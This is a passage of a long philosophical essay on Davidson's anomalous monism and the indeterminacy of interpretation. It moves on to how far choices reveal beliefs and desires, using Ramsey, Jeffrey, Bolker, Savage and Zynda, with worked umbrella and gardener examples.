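Mental facts can depend on physical facts even if nobody can define the mental in physical terms. Davidson illustrated this with a result of Tarski's about truth. Tarski proved that if a consistent formal language can express some arithmetic and describe the spelling of its own sentences, no such description, however complicated, picks out all the true sentences and no others. Yet two sentences with the same spelling can't differ in truth, so truth in the language supervenes on spelling even though the language can't define it by spelling.

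Davidson warned against pressing the comparison with Tarski too far, since he had no proof like Tarski's. He also conceded that some physical description might apply to all and only the events that are cases of believing in life on Mars. If there are only finitely many such events, a long list of them would be such a description. But the list would give no reason to expect anything about a case not on it.

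Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, found the comparison with Tarski misleading. Patrick Suppes, an American philosopher who had run experiments on decision-making with Davidson more than twenty years earlier, agreed that psychology can't be reduced to physics in any important sense. But Tarski's result takes only a few sentences to state because Tarski and others had first made the theory behind it explicit. Davidson gave few hints about how to do the same for his own arguments, and Suppes doubted that those arguments could fix the limits of all future psychology.

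Supervenience is also consistent with indeterminacy, because physical duplicates can share more than one acceptable interpretation. This doesn't show that any real person has more than one. But if both accounts of Davidson's remarks about the teal scarf are acceptable, a scientist who knew all the physical facts could deduce whatever the accounts agree on, such as that Davidson believes the scarf is made of wool. She could also deduce that each account of the colour words fits him, but not that either is the only correct one.

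If she applied one account to Davidson and the other to his duplicate, she would describe two physically identical men as mentally different. But she would have changed her method of interpretation between them, so the difference would be in how she described them.

According to Yalowitz, Davidson came to accept only a weak form of this dependence, called weak supervenience, which holds within the actual world. On this view, the same physical facts might have gone with different mental facts, or with none, if history or the laws of nature had been different. If so, the scientist cannot deduce the mental facts from a complete physical description alone. She also has to know which mental facts go with which physical facts in the actual world, and without definitions she would presumably have to learn this from observed cases.

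### Emeralds, emerires and laws

Only some generalisations gain support from their instances. Each green emerald we find is a reason to expect the next one to be green, and to think that a given stone would have been green if it had been an emerald. Philosophers call such generalisations lawlike. "Everyone in this room is under forty" isn't lawlike, because even if the first ten people we check are under forty, that is no reason to think that anyone else who might have walked in would have been. "All emeralds are grue" isn't lawlike either. Lewis thought this was because being grue is a much less natural property than being green.

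Davidson thought that a property is suitable or unsuitable for a law only in combination with another property. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Davidson defined an "emerire" as an emerald if someone examines it before that date, and otherwise as a sapphire. "All emerires are grue" therefore follows from two ordinary laws, that emeralds are green and that sapphires are blue. Davidson saw no reason to deny that this generalization is itself lawlike. He concluded that "grue" is acceptable in a law about emerires but not in one about emeralds.

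Davidson then suggested that mental and physical terms are as badly matched as "emerald" and "grue", but immediately qualified this. Grue emeralds from before the date give no reason to expect grue ones afterwards. By contrast, if people whose brains are in a certain state have usually wanted a drink, that is often a good reason to expect the next person in that state to want one. He denied only that anyone could turn such rules of thumb into strict laws, which allow for everything that could interfere. A strict law can still be probabilistic, as long as nothing further could explain why an event did or did not happen.

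Davidson distinguished two kinds of rough generalisation. "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" fails on a mountain, but a physicist can correct it by mentioning air pressure, then dissolved salt, and so on, always in the terms of physics. Davidson called generalisations that can be made more precise in their own vocabulary "homonomic". "People who see rain coming take their umbrellas" fails for someone who wants to get wet or who has just broken her arm. The broken arm is not a psychological fact, so adding more beliefs and desires will never produce a law without exceptions. Davidson called generalisations "heteronomic" if they give us reason to think there is a precise law that can be stated only in a different vocabulary.

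In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physical Causal Closure, Nomic Generalizations, and the Cause-Law Principle*, Yalowitz argues that this distinction begs the question. The law about umbrellas might need to mention both wishes and broken arms. Davidson's two categories exclude any strict law that mixes the vocabularies, but he wanted to find out whether there can be such laws. Yalowitz recommends setting the distinction aside and asking whether any law that mentions beliefs or desires could be strict.

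### Anomalous monism

Davidson needed the claim that no such law is possible for his theory of mind and body, which he called anomalous monism. It rests on three principles:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them. For example, if a sailor sees a ship approaching, the ship has caused him to believe that it is there.
2. If one event causes another, some strict law covers the two events.
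3. No strict law allows anyone to predict or explain events described in mental terms.

These principles seem to conflict, since the first two require laws that the third excludes. Davidson reconciled them by distinguishing events from the ways people describe them. Suppose the woman's noticing the rain causes her arm to move. Some strict law covers the two events, but by the third principle it can't describe one of them as noticing rain. The noticing must therefore have another description that appears in the law. Davidson thought only physics could supply strict laws, so he concluded that the noticing is also a physical event. Most earlier philosophers who identified mental events with physical ones thought we would first have to discover laws connecting the two kinds. Davidson instead used the absence of such laws as a premise in his argument that the events are identical.

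Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't help anyone work out what another person thinks. Davidson noted that even if every mental event is also a physical event, someone could know the whole physical history of the world and still be unable to predict a single event described in mental terms. In 1999 he wrote that strict laws would describe the distribution of matter and forces over regions much larger than a person. This makes the task harder, because the physical description of someone's decision might then cover a great deal besides the decision. Yalowitz thinks this is a fundamental change in Davidson's theory and that critics have largely overlooked it.

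Davidson argued in 1963 that if someone has several reasons for doing something, the reason she acts on is the one that causes her to do it. A man who moves his hand may want to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and greet a friend, but perhaps only one of these desires caused the movement. Similarly, if the woman who picks up the umbrella wants both to stay dry and to return it to her colleague, there may be a fact about which desire caused her to pick it up. But to work out this fact from the physical record, a scientist would have to know which brain events were connected with which desire, and she could not learn that from anomalous monism.

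Supervenience also causes trouble for the third principle. If people who are completely alike physically are also alike mentally, there seems to be a strict law that anyone in exactly the woman's physical condition notices the rain. Davidson replied in 1993 that a mental difference requires some physical difference, but not the same one in every case. Yalowitz objects that this only multiplies the laws, because there will be one for every physical condition in which people notice rain. William Child, a defender of Davidson, answers that such laws would be too detailed to be useful for prediction, but Yalowitz thinks this is true of any strict law. Yalowitz prefers another of Davidson's suggestions, that mental facts depend on physical facts only when other things are equal, though he is unsure whether such a loose dependence would satisfy a materialist.

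*A dilemma for anomalous monism* examines a dilemma often credited to Jaegwon Kim. According to the dilemma, weak supervenience doesn't explain how the mental depends on the physical, while a stronger form that also covers other possible worlds is incompatible with anomalous monism. The article argues that this is a false dilemma, but that a related one remains unresolved. The thesis that the facts leave more than one interpretation correct doesn't depend on how that one is resolved, because even if there is a strict law for people in the woman's exact condition, it may determine only which interpretations of them are acceptable.

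### Matching brain states with beliefs

In *Belief, Rationality and Psychophysical Laws*, Jackman imagines a "cerebroscope", a machine that describes anyone's brain in as much detail as researchers want. The researchers find that everyone they have scanned in a certain brain state believed that rhubarb is nourishing. As with the N400, they had to interpret what people said and did before they could match the brain state with a belief.

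Davidson would say that the correlation can't be a strict law. Jackman compares it with the discovery that all the rooks anyone has seen are small wooden towers. A piece is a rook because of how it moves in the game, so a rook of another shape could turn up at any time. The machine might one day detect the brain state in a woman who could not reasonably believe that rhubarb is nourishing, given everything else she thinks. According to Davidson, the interpreter would have to conclude that she does not believe it, because to have beliefs at all is to be largely rational. The correlation would then fail, since she would have the brain state without the belief.

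Jackman replies that this argument uses two different standards of rationality. The demanding standard requires a person to have no inconsistent beliefs and to draw every conclusion that follows from what she believes. Nobody meets this standard, so a conflict with some remote consequence of her other beliefs is a poor reason to reject the machine's reading. The minimal standard requires only the inferences that any mind makes. Interpreters must respect that standard, but a brain might be organised so that it never violates it. The philosopher Brian Loar proposed fifteen simple logical constraints of this kind. For example, someone who believes that it is neither raining nor snowing does not believe that it is raining. Loar thought that each belief could be a functional state, a state identified by how it interacts with other states and not by what it is made of. A machine that detected such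 states would never report a belief that broke the constraints.

If Jackman is right, correlations between brain states and beliefs may be more reliable than Davidson allowed. But they would still reflect the interpretations the researchers started from. Suppose two teams scan Davidson whenever he looks at something teal and calls it green. One team has decided he misjudges teal things, so it correlates his brain state with a false belief that the thing is green. The other has decided he uses "green" more broadly, so it correlates the same state with a true belief that the thing is green or bluish. When he calls the next teal thing green, both teams will have predicted the scan and the word correctly. The new case supports both generalisations equally, so repeating the experiment won't help them choose.

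### Laws and acceptable schemes

Davidson traced the absence of strict laws partly to indeterminacy, but he denied that having many acceptable schemes of interpretation was enough to rule such laws out. Yalowitz explains that if three interpretations fit everyone in a certain physical condition, there could still be three laws, one for each interpretation. A single law could also state that people in this condition satisfy one of the three, or state only what all three have in common. Such laws are easy to formulate when the interpretations differ by a mechanical rule, as they do in the case of Rome.

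Davidson's own explanation is that an interpreter must always be ready to revise. Suppose a scientist adopts the account on which her subject misjudges teal things, and spends a week matching his beliefs with his brain states. He then explains that he has always called such shades green but knows that other people don't. His remark makes much better sense if he was using "green" more broadly than they do, so she has to go back and change the beliefs she recorded. If she refuses because she has already chosen her scheme, she is no longer measuring his beliefs, since what he believes depends on what makes the best sense of him overall. To be safe from revision, she would have to choose a scheme that was acceptable in the light of all possible evidence, and Davidson said that "this is a choice we cannot make".

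This may be a good reason for scientists not to expect strict laws, but it has less force when the evidence is complete. Lewis's all-knowing interpreter already has every fact about what Karl would do in any situation, so she will never learn anything that forces her to revise. She could pick an acceptable scheme and keep it. The argument about revision leaves open whether more than one scheme would be acceptable.

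Other philosophers have tried to give Davidson a better argument against laws connecting brain states with beliefs. According to Kim, laws that matched each belief with a brain state would let us derive principles of rationality from physics. One such principle is that someone who believes that it is Tuesday, and that the shop is closed if it is Tuesday, must also believe that the shop is closed. Kim thought this was necessarily true, whereas the laws of physics could have been different, so the principle would no longer be necessary if physics explained it. Yalowitz objects that Davidson did not accept such principles as strict laws about what people believe, because people sometimes miss even simple consequences of their beliefs. According to *Anomalous Monism*, an entry in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind*, others reply that laws connecting brains with beliefs might preserve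 the rational connections between the beliefs.

The handbook also presents an argument by Child that bears more closely on indeterminacy. Suppose the woman with the umbrella believes that the forecast is never wrong and that it predicted rain today, but the day stays dry. She can give up her faith in the forecast or decide that she misheard it. Logic requires her to change her mind about something but doesn't determine what, so an interpreter can't work out which belief she will give up just from knowing that she is rational. Child concludes that no complete set of rules fixes what a rational person will think, and that physical facts therefore can't fix it. This conclusion is too quick, because the interpreter may have other evidence. If she ignores the forecast the next morning, she has probably lost faith in it. The example does show that the rules of rationality alone won't decide between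 interpretations.

According to Yalowitz, every proposed argument against laws relies on some feature of mental states that either also belongs to physical states or does not obviously prevent laws. But even a successful argument would not establish that beliefs are indeterminate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation and Supervenience*, he notes that hurricanes do not stand in strict lawlike relations to the catastrophes they cause, and there is still a fact about whether a hurricane struck a town. Conversely, a philosopher can reject Davidson's theory of mind and body without rejecting his view of interpretation. Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, abandons anomalous monism but accepts an account of mind and meaning based on interpretation.

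### Choosing the best explanation

In everyday life we usually credit people with the beliefs and desires that best explain what they do, rather than deducing them or applying a law. Davidson's interpreter does much the same when he looks for a theory on which the speaker is consistent and believes truths. A scientist would also want the theory to be simple and to predict what the speaker does next, but these four standards can conflict.

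Suppose that over thirty summer evenings, ten of them wet, a gardener waters his tomatoes on all but two, when there is a downpour. He says he does it only for the tomatoes. One interpreter concludes that he wants healthy plants and believes that rain never reaches the roots. Another thinks the gardener knows that rain waters the soil, but also enjoys a quiet half-hour outside and doesn't admit this to himself.

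| | He thinks rain doesn't reach the roots | He enjoys the half-hour outside |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | wrong about the soil on ten evenings | wrong about his own motives |
| Consistency | his beliefs agree with one another | he believes that he waters only for the plants, and also that they don't need it when it rains |
| Simplicity | one desire | two desires |
| Prediction | 28 of the 30 evenings | all 30, since a downpour spoils the quiet |

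The first account is simpler and makes the gardener more consistent, while the second makes fewer of his beliefs false and predicts better. Which one an interpreter prefers will depend on whether they care more about consistency or prediction. Someone who prefers the first could explain the two missed evenings by adding that the gardener dislikes getting soaked, but that account would then need a second desire too. Interpreters could also disagree about the number of false beliefs, since being wrong about the soil on ten evenings could count as ten mistakes or as one mistake about rain. Simplicity alone can't settle the choice, because a mathematical result shows that absurd accounts of what someone wants can be among the simplest that fit the behaviour.

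More evidence would probably settle the matter. The interpreters could dig up wet soil and show it to the gardener, and if he carried on watering in the rain, the first account would look much worse. The example shows only that the standards can rank two interpretations differently at a given time. For the gardener's beliefs to be indeterminate, the conflict would have to remain after every further observation, and there would have to be nothing that made one way of weighing the standards correct. Davidson gave no example in "Mental Events" in which the conflict clearly remains.

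### Is physics any better off?

Scientists often face conflicts of this kind. An astronomer may find that one orbit for a comet is simpler but another fits two more of her observations. She doesn't conclude that there is no fact about where the comet went. If psychology is in the same position, a tie between interpretations is no reason to say that there is no fact about what the gardener believes. This is Chomsky's objection to Quine again, and Suppes's comparison of psychology with physics makes it harder to dismiss.

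Davidson said that physics, unlike psychology, deals with a closed and deterministic system. He also emphasized that mental states depend on one another as a whole. Suppes answered that much of physics resembles psychology in these respects. Fundamental physics is statistical, and in quantum mechanics a measurement disturbs the system it measures, so nobody could observe a perfectly closed one. Field theories describe wholes that are hard to divide into independent parts. Psychologists can't ignore what happens on the smallest scale either, because the eye can respond to roughly a single quantum of light and the nose to a few molecules.

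Some of this misses Davidson's point. As Yalowitz explains, a law can be strict even if it is probabilistic, and Davidson accepted in 1970 that the final theory of physics might be probabilistic. He had also acknowledged that physical theories are holistic. Still, Suppes makes it difficult to argue for indeterminacy just by listing ways psychology falls short of an ideal science.

Suppes also thought that psychology has serious statistical laws of its own. His example was a simple model of learning. Before a child learns a concept, she answers correctly by luck with probability *p*. On each trial, she learns the concept with probability *c*, and afterwards she always answers correctly. The probability of a correct answer on trial *n* is then 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)^(*n* − 1). If *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, the probability is 0.5 on the first trial, 0.6 on the second and 0.68 on the third. Suppes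 applied models of this type to children learning elementary mathematical concepts. The children never saw the same figure twice, so they couldn't succeed by memorising the answers.

Nobody can observe the moment when a child learns the concept, so psychologists infer it from the pattern of her answers. Suppes thought this was little different from studying radioactive atoms, whose decay probabilities physicists can't observe directly either. The model is good evidence that psychologists can establish statistical laws about hidden mental states. But it doesn't determine exactly which concept a child has learned, because the same equation fits any two concepts that would lead her to give the same answers about every figure.

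Davidson and Suppes disagreed most directly about what a choice reveals. Davidson had written that a man who takes an apple rather than a pear may prefer apples, or whatever is on his left, or whatever is red rather than yellow. Repeating the test helps only if the experimenter can tell what the man regards as the same choice. Davidson therefore thought a theory of choice needs a theory of what people mean by their words. Suppes replied that this is a standard problem of experimental design. A physicist who thinks a certain force is moving particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes. The psychologist can swap the fruit around or offer a yellow apple. Researchers also draw definite conclusions about which sugar solutions animals prefer, without any speech to interpret.

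Suppes also doubted that people can explain their own important decisions, and thought it "a fantasy of rationality" to suppose they can. If Suppes is right, the gardener's statement that he waters only for the sake of the tomatoes is weak evidence against the second account of him.

In practice, Suppes is surely right that good experiments rule out many of the rival explanations of a choice. But the man's choice, unlike the particle's path, depends on how he sees the fruit. When the experimenter swaps the apple and the pear, she assumes that he still sees the choice as one between an apple and a pear, which is a further claim about his mind. She can test this assumption too, but only by making others of the same sort.

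This difference alone does not show that ties in psychology are special, because physicists also test their assumptions together. Davidson also needs a difference in what makes a theory correct. The astronomer treats simplicity and fit as signs of where the comet went, and these signs can conflict even though the comet followed a single path. According to the exhaustion claim, if two accounts of the gardener are equally good when all the evidence is in, there is no further fact for either to have missed. Someone who rejects that claim can treat the standards of interpretation as signs of what the gardener believes and desires, just as the astronomer treats simplicity and fit as signs of the comet's path.

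## How far choices reveal beliefs and desires

The woman's choice to take her umbrella depends both on how likely she thinks rain is and on how much she minds getting wet, so that choice alone reveals neither. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, found a way to work out both from a person's choices alone, as long as the person is rational. If his method works without hidden assumptions, an interpreter who attributes a different belief to someone can't always make up for it by attributing a different desire.

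### Ramsey's method

Ramsey considered choices between options that offer one thing if some proposition is true and another if it is false. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* calls these conditional prospects. Ramsey began with what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one that the person doesn't care about for its own sake. For most people, the proposition that a coin will land heads is a reasonable example.

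Suppose the woman would rather have a theatre ticket than a box of chocolates. She is offered two bets. The first gives her the ticket if the coin lands heads and the chocolates if it lands tails, and the second swaps the prizes. If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the first bet. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, she must believe to degree one half that the coin will land heads.

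We can then use the coin to put her desires on a scale, with the chocolates at 0 and the ticket at 1. If she would be equally happy with a scarf or with a coin toss between the ticket and the chocolates, the scarf is worth 0.5 to her. If a dinner is as good to her as a toss between the ticket and the scarf, it is worth 0.75. MacBride and Marion (2023) work out the general rule in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*. If she is indifferent between a toss that gives her *w* on heads and *z* on tails and a toss that gives her *x* on heads and *y* on tails, then the difference in value between *w* and *x* is the same as the difference between *y* and *z*.

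Once we have assigned numbers to her desires, we can assign them to the rest of her beliefs. Suppose she is indifferent between the dinner and a bet that gives her the ticket if it rains tomorrow and the chocolates if it doesn't. If *P* is the degree to which she expects rain, the bet is worth *P* × 1 + (1 − *P*) × 0, which equals *P*. The dinner is worth 0.75, so she believes to degree 0.75 that it will rain.

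The method gives consistent answers only if her choices fit certain patterns. For example, if she prefers the ticket to the dinner and the dinner to the scarf, she must prefer the ticket to the scarf. Davidson defended these requirements in "A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action". He thought they were part of the concepts of belief and preference, and he noted that nobody who meets them can be drawn into a set of bets that is certain to lose. Ramsey's method starts from one attitude, preference, and uses it to measure belief and strength of desire, so, as Davidson pointed out, it does not reduce psychology to anything else. An interpreter who has only non-psychological facts would first have to establish what the woman prefers.

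### Betting in the laboratory

Davidson had tried the method himself. In *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach* (1957), he, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel reported experiments in which students bet for small sums. The experimenters needed an event that students thought exactly as likely as not and had no feelings about. A coin might not do, since some people favour heads, so they used a die with the nonsense word ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. A person who has to choose can't show that she is indifferent, but if an extra cent on either word is enough to make her bet on it, she must think the two about equally likely. Bets on the die let the experimenters measure, within limits, how much different sums were worth to most of the students.

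This was good evidence that Ramsey's method can work on real people, but the experimenters had to explain the bets in words. Davidson later said that subjects in such experiments really choose between sentences, and that experimenters assume they know what the sentences mean to the subjects. He thought experimental results had repeatedly challenged this assumption. A student who makes an odd choice may have odd preferences or may have misunderstood the bet.

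Suppes replied that no science meets Davidson's standard. A physicist's handling of her apparatus corresponds to a psychologist's instructions to his subjects, and physicists don't include a theory of their own actions in the theories they test. Suppes wrote that a theory complete enough to satisfy Davidson would be "science made in heaven and not on earth". This is a good defence of the experiments, but it doesn't remove the assumption about meaning. Davidson wanted to know how someone who did not already speak the student's language could justify that assumption.

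Davidson also ran an experiment with the psychologist Merrill Carlsmith, which he described in "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974). Subjects chose between every pair in a small set of options, then made the same choices again in later sessions. The options were complicated enough that people couldn't remember what they had chosen before, and nobody received a payoff until the end. At first, people sometimes chose one option over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. These inconsistencies gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was almost perfectly consistent.

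Davidson concluded that merely making choices changes later ones, so a theory that gives each person a fixed set of preferences can't predict accurately over time. But to his surprise, almost all the inconsistencies disappeared when he took the option each person chose more often across all the sessions as the one she really preferred. It looked as if people had consistent values from the start and became better at acting on them. He couldn't construct a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

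The result suggests that a person's preferences involve more than any single choice reveals. It doesn't show that her choices fix those preferences without help from an interpreter, because an interpreter who treats the less frequent choice as a slip is already making her out to be reasonable. Davidson was willing to accept this. He doubted that anything could clearly show that someone, at a single time, preferred one thing to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. He compared the rule against such circular preferences to the rule about longer and shorter rods.

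### Preferring one sentence to be true

Davidson wanted a method that would measure beliefs and desires without assuming that the interpreter knew what the subject's words meant. He set one out in 1980 and returned to it in 1990. His evidence was the subject's preference that one sentence rather than another be true. An interpreter might be able to tell that a woman would rather "Es regnet" were true than "Es schneit" before knowing what either sentence meant. Davidson had earlier relied on which sentences people hold true, but he came to think that holding a sentence true, unlike preferring it to be true, had no direct connection with action.

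Davidson could not use Ramsey's bets, because an interpreter can't tell that a sentence describes a bet without already understanding much of the language. A bet also connects two events, such as a coin landing heads and a theatre ticket arriving, and the subject has to believe in the connection. He therefore turned to the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose version of decision theory doesn't use bets.

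Jeffrey assigned both a probability and a desirability to every proposition. Roughly, a proposition's desirability is how welcome the news would be that it is true. If *X* and *Y* can't both be true, the desirability of "*X* or *Y*" is an average of their desirabilities, weighted by how probable they are:

des(*X* or *Y*) = [*P*(*X*) × des(*X*) + *P*(*Y*) × des(*Y*)] / [*P*(*X*) + *P*(*Y*)]

A tautology, such as "Either the train is late or it isn't", is no news, so Jeffrey gave it a desirability of 0. The formula therefore connects how probable a proposition is with how desirable it and its negation are. Suppose that, for a traveller, the train's being on time has desirability 1 and its being late has desirability −3. The average of these, weighted by probability, must be 0, so she must believe to degree 0.75 that the train will be on time, since 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0. The train's being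 on time has the desirability closer to 0 because she already expects it.

To apply Jeffrey's theory to sentences he doesn't understand, an interpreter has to know which ones are negations or combinations of others. Davidson solved this with the expression "not both", which can be used to define "not", "and" and "or". For example, "not *X*" means "not both *X* and *X*". Jeffrey's theory requires preferences between sentences that contain "not both" to follow a certain pattern, partly because a sentence and its negation can't both be better news than a tautology. Davidson, with help from the logician Stig Kanger, described a pattern that no other way of joining two sentences would produce. An interpreter who finds it can identify "not both", define the other connectives and then work out how probable and how desirable the subject thinks every sentence is.

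The interpreter still doesn't know what any simple sentence means. He finds that out much as he did with "Es regnet", but he now looks at how confident the speaker is of each sentence, not just whether she holds it true.

This is an ingenious answer to the worry that experimenters take meanings for granted, but someone can prefer a sentence to be true without choosing to make it true. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the case of selfish twins who think alike and must each decide separately whether to cooperate. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and her sister gets 7. Suppose one twin thinks there is a 90% chance that her sister will do the same as her. The news that she will cooperate has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0, or 4.5, and the news that she won't has a desirability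 of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7, or 1.6. But whatever her sister does, she gets more by not cooperating, so most people think it would be rational for her to refuse. If she did, an interpreter who assumed that she chose whatever she would most like to hear would get her preferences backwards.

Broome concludes that Jeffrey's theory is better as an account of what people value than of how they decide. Davidson could accept this, but his interpreter would need another way to find out which sentences a speaker prefers to be true in cases like this one.

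### The same preferences with different beliefs

Even if an interpreter knows all of someone's preferences between sentences, Jeffrey's theory doesn't always fix her beliefs. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved exactly how much it leaves open, for cases in which every proposition can be divided into more specific ones. According to his theorem, as Broome presents it, if a probability function *P* and a desirability function des fit someone's preferences, then another pair, *P′* and des′, fits them too if and only if there are numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* such that, for every proposition *X*:

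*P′*(*X*) = *P*(*X*) × (*c* × des(*X*) + *d*)

des′(*X*) = (*a* × des(*X*) + *b*) / (*c* × des(*X*) + *d*)

The four numbers must meet three conditions:

- *ad* − *bc* is greater than 0, so that the new desirabilities come in the same order as the old ones.
- *c* × des(*T*) + *d* = 1, where *T* is a tautology, so that a tautology still has probability 1.
- *c* × des(*X*) + *d* is greater than 0 for every *X*, so that no probability becomes zero or negative.

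To apply the theorem to the woman with the umbrella, suppose she gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each. Dry weather has desirability 1 for her, and rain has desirability −1. Let *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1. The probability of dry weather becomes 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.75, and its desirability becomes 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The desirability of rain becomes −1/0.5, or −2. The table adds made-up numbers for whether she takes the umbrella.

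| | Rain as likely as not | Rain unlikely but worse |
|---|---|---|
| It stays dry | probability 0.5, desirability 1 | probability 0.75, desirability 0.67 |
| It rains | probability 0.5, desirability −1 | probability 0.25, desirability −2 |
| Dry, and she has no umbrella | probability 0.25, desirability 1.2 | probability 0.40, desirability 0.75 |
| Dry, and she has the umbrella | probability 0.25, desirability 0.8 | probability 0.35, desirability 0.57 |
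| Rain, and she has the umbrella | probability 0.25, desirability −0.5 | probability 0.19, desirability −0.67 |
| Rain, and she has no umbrella | probability 0.25, desirability −1.5 | probability 0.06, desirability −6 |
| She takes the umbrella | desirability 0.15 | desirability 0.14 |
| She leaves it at home | desirability −0.15 | desirability −0.16 |

Both accounts put all eight possibilities in the same order, and on both she prefers to take the umbrella. But on one she thinks there is an even chance of rain, and on the other she thinks rain is unlikely and dreads being caught in it without an umbrella. Other values of *c* give further accounts. If she values nothing above 1.2 or below −1.5, the probability she assigns to rain could be anything between about 17% and 92%.

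This is a precise version of the trade-off between belief and desire, and it holds even if the interpreter knows all her preferences. Davidson thought it fitting that decision theory should have the same sort of looseness he expected in the interpretation of language.

But the trade-off has limits. If she finds a proposition neither better nor worse than a tautology, its probability can't change, because the formula multiplies it by 1. So if she doesn't care how an ordinary coin lands, and no other news comes with the result, her preferences fix how likely she thinks it is to land heads.

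All her probabilities are fixed in one special case, when there is no limit to how good or how bad things could be for her. Then *c* must be zero, because a positive *c* would give a negative probability to any bad enough prospect, and a negative *c* would do the same to any good enough one. Once *c* is zero, *d* must be 1, so every probability stays as it was and only the scale for desirability can change. Broome finds it hard to say what preferences this case requires. There must be no best and no worst prospect, but that isn't enough, and he finds Jeffrey's exact condition hard to grasp intuitively. It would therefore be rash to assume that ordinary people's preferences meet it.

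The two accounts in the table also differ in ways that matter to an interpreter who considers more than her preferences. On the first, she thinks there is an even chance of rain whether or not she takes the umbrella. On the second, she thinks the chance of rain is 35% if she takes the umbrella and only 14% if she leaves it at home. That might make sense if she expected to check the forecast before deciding. But if she has already seen a forecast that gave an even chance of rain, Lewis's version of charity favours the first account, on which she believes the forecast. Bolker's theorem shows that preferences alone don't settle her beliefs, but it leaves open whether her preferences and evidence together do.

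An interpreter could also collect more preferences. Broome, following Bolker and Jeffrey, explains that other theories fix beliefs more tightly because they use choices between bets in which any outcome can depend on any event. Some of these bets are impossible. For example, a person might have to say how much she would like it to be fine tomorrow if a coin lands heads and wet if it lands tails, though no coin controls the weather. She can imagine such a bet, but an interpreter would have to use words to ask her about it, which Davidson wanted to avoid.

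### Desires that depend on the weather

The American statistician Leonard Savage published the best known of these theories in 1954. In it, an act leads to an outcome in each possible state of the world, and the agent's preferences between acts yield a single set of probabilities. But this set is unique only if we assume that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

Suppose the woman thinks there is a 0.5 chance of rain. If she takes the umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it, an outcome worth 6 to her in any weather. Leaving it is worth 0 to her if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. An interpreter can instead take her to believe that the chance of rain is 0.8 if he also multiplies all her utilities in rain by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and all her utilities in dry weather by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5.

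| | Rain 0.5, dry 0.5 | Rain 0.8, dry 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 | 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 |
| Leave it at home | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 25 = 5 |

The probabilities differ between the two accounts, but each probability multiplied by the corresponding utility is the same in both, so no further bet on the weather could distinguish them. The account with the higher chance of rain does oddly imply that arriving dry with an umbrella to carry would be worth four times as much to her in dry weather as in rain.

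In other cases, a desire can quite naturally depend on the state of the world. Suppose a man turns down a bet that would pay him £100 if he became seriously ill next year. He may think he is unlikely to fall ill, or that money would be of little use to him if he did. Choices sometimes reveal that a person's values depend on the circumstances. If someone prefers a sun hat to an umbrella in dry weather but the umbrella in rain, the order of his preferences changes with the weather, and Savage's theory can't represent them if it treats the hat and the umbrella as the outcomes. But if the circumstances change how much everything matters to him without changing the order of his preferences, his choices won't reveal the change.

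Savage compares the probabilities of two states by attaching the same prize to each. He couldn't do this if we tried to restore uniqueness by describing outcomes more fully, because the prize would then change with the state. "£100 while ill" and "£100 while well", for example, would be different outcomes, each with only one value. Moreover, only a complete description of the world would have a value that doesn't depend on beliefs about what else might happen. Broome says that even a fairly specific outcome, such as a refreshing swim with friends, owes part of its value to beliefs about what might follow, such as cramp or even drowning.

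The assumption that values don't depend on the state is therefore a claim about what people desire, and their bets can't confirm it. An interpreter may have good reasons to accept this assumption for umbrellas and reject it for illness, but those reasons come from what he already knows about people.

### Zynda's rival numbers

In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Lyle Zynda raised a more radical doubt. Ramsey and Savage proved that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, she can be represented as having degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability. Zynda pointed out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that don't obey those laws, unless one assumes that people maximise expected utility.

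His example replaces each probability *P* with 9*P* + 1, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. If the woman thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, her degree of belief in each is 5.5. These add up to 11, although her degree of belief that it will either rain or stay dry is only 10. To predict her choices with these numbers, the interpreter also changes the rule for combining them with utilities. He multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her degree of belief, subtracts the utility, and adds up the results. Taking the umbrella is then worth (5.5 × 6 − 6) + (5.5 × 6 − 6), or 54, and leaving it is worth (5.5 × 0 − 0) + (5.5 × 10 − 10), or 45. These are nine times the original values of 6 and 5, so she still takes the umbrella.

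If her preferences fit both sets of numbers, they don't show that her beliefs obey the laws of probability. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg also criticise attempts to use theorems like Savage's to say what degrees of belief are.

It is less clear that Zynda's numbers describe a different state of mind. The philosopher Alan Hájek replied in 2008 that calling rational beliefs probabilities standardly means that they obey the usual axioms, which Zynda's numbers break. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* objects that this reply makes sense only if each belief has one correct number. There can be more than one good way to assign numbers to a belief, because a belief, like the length of a table, isn't itself a number.

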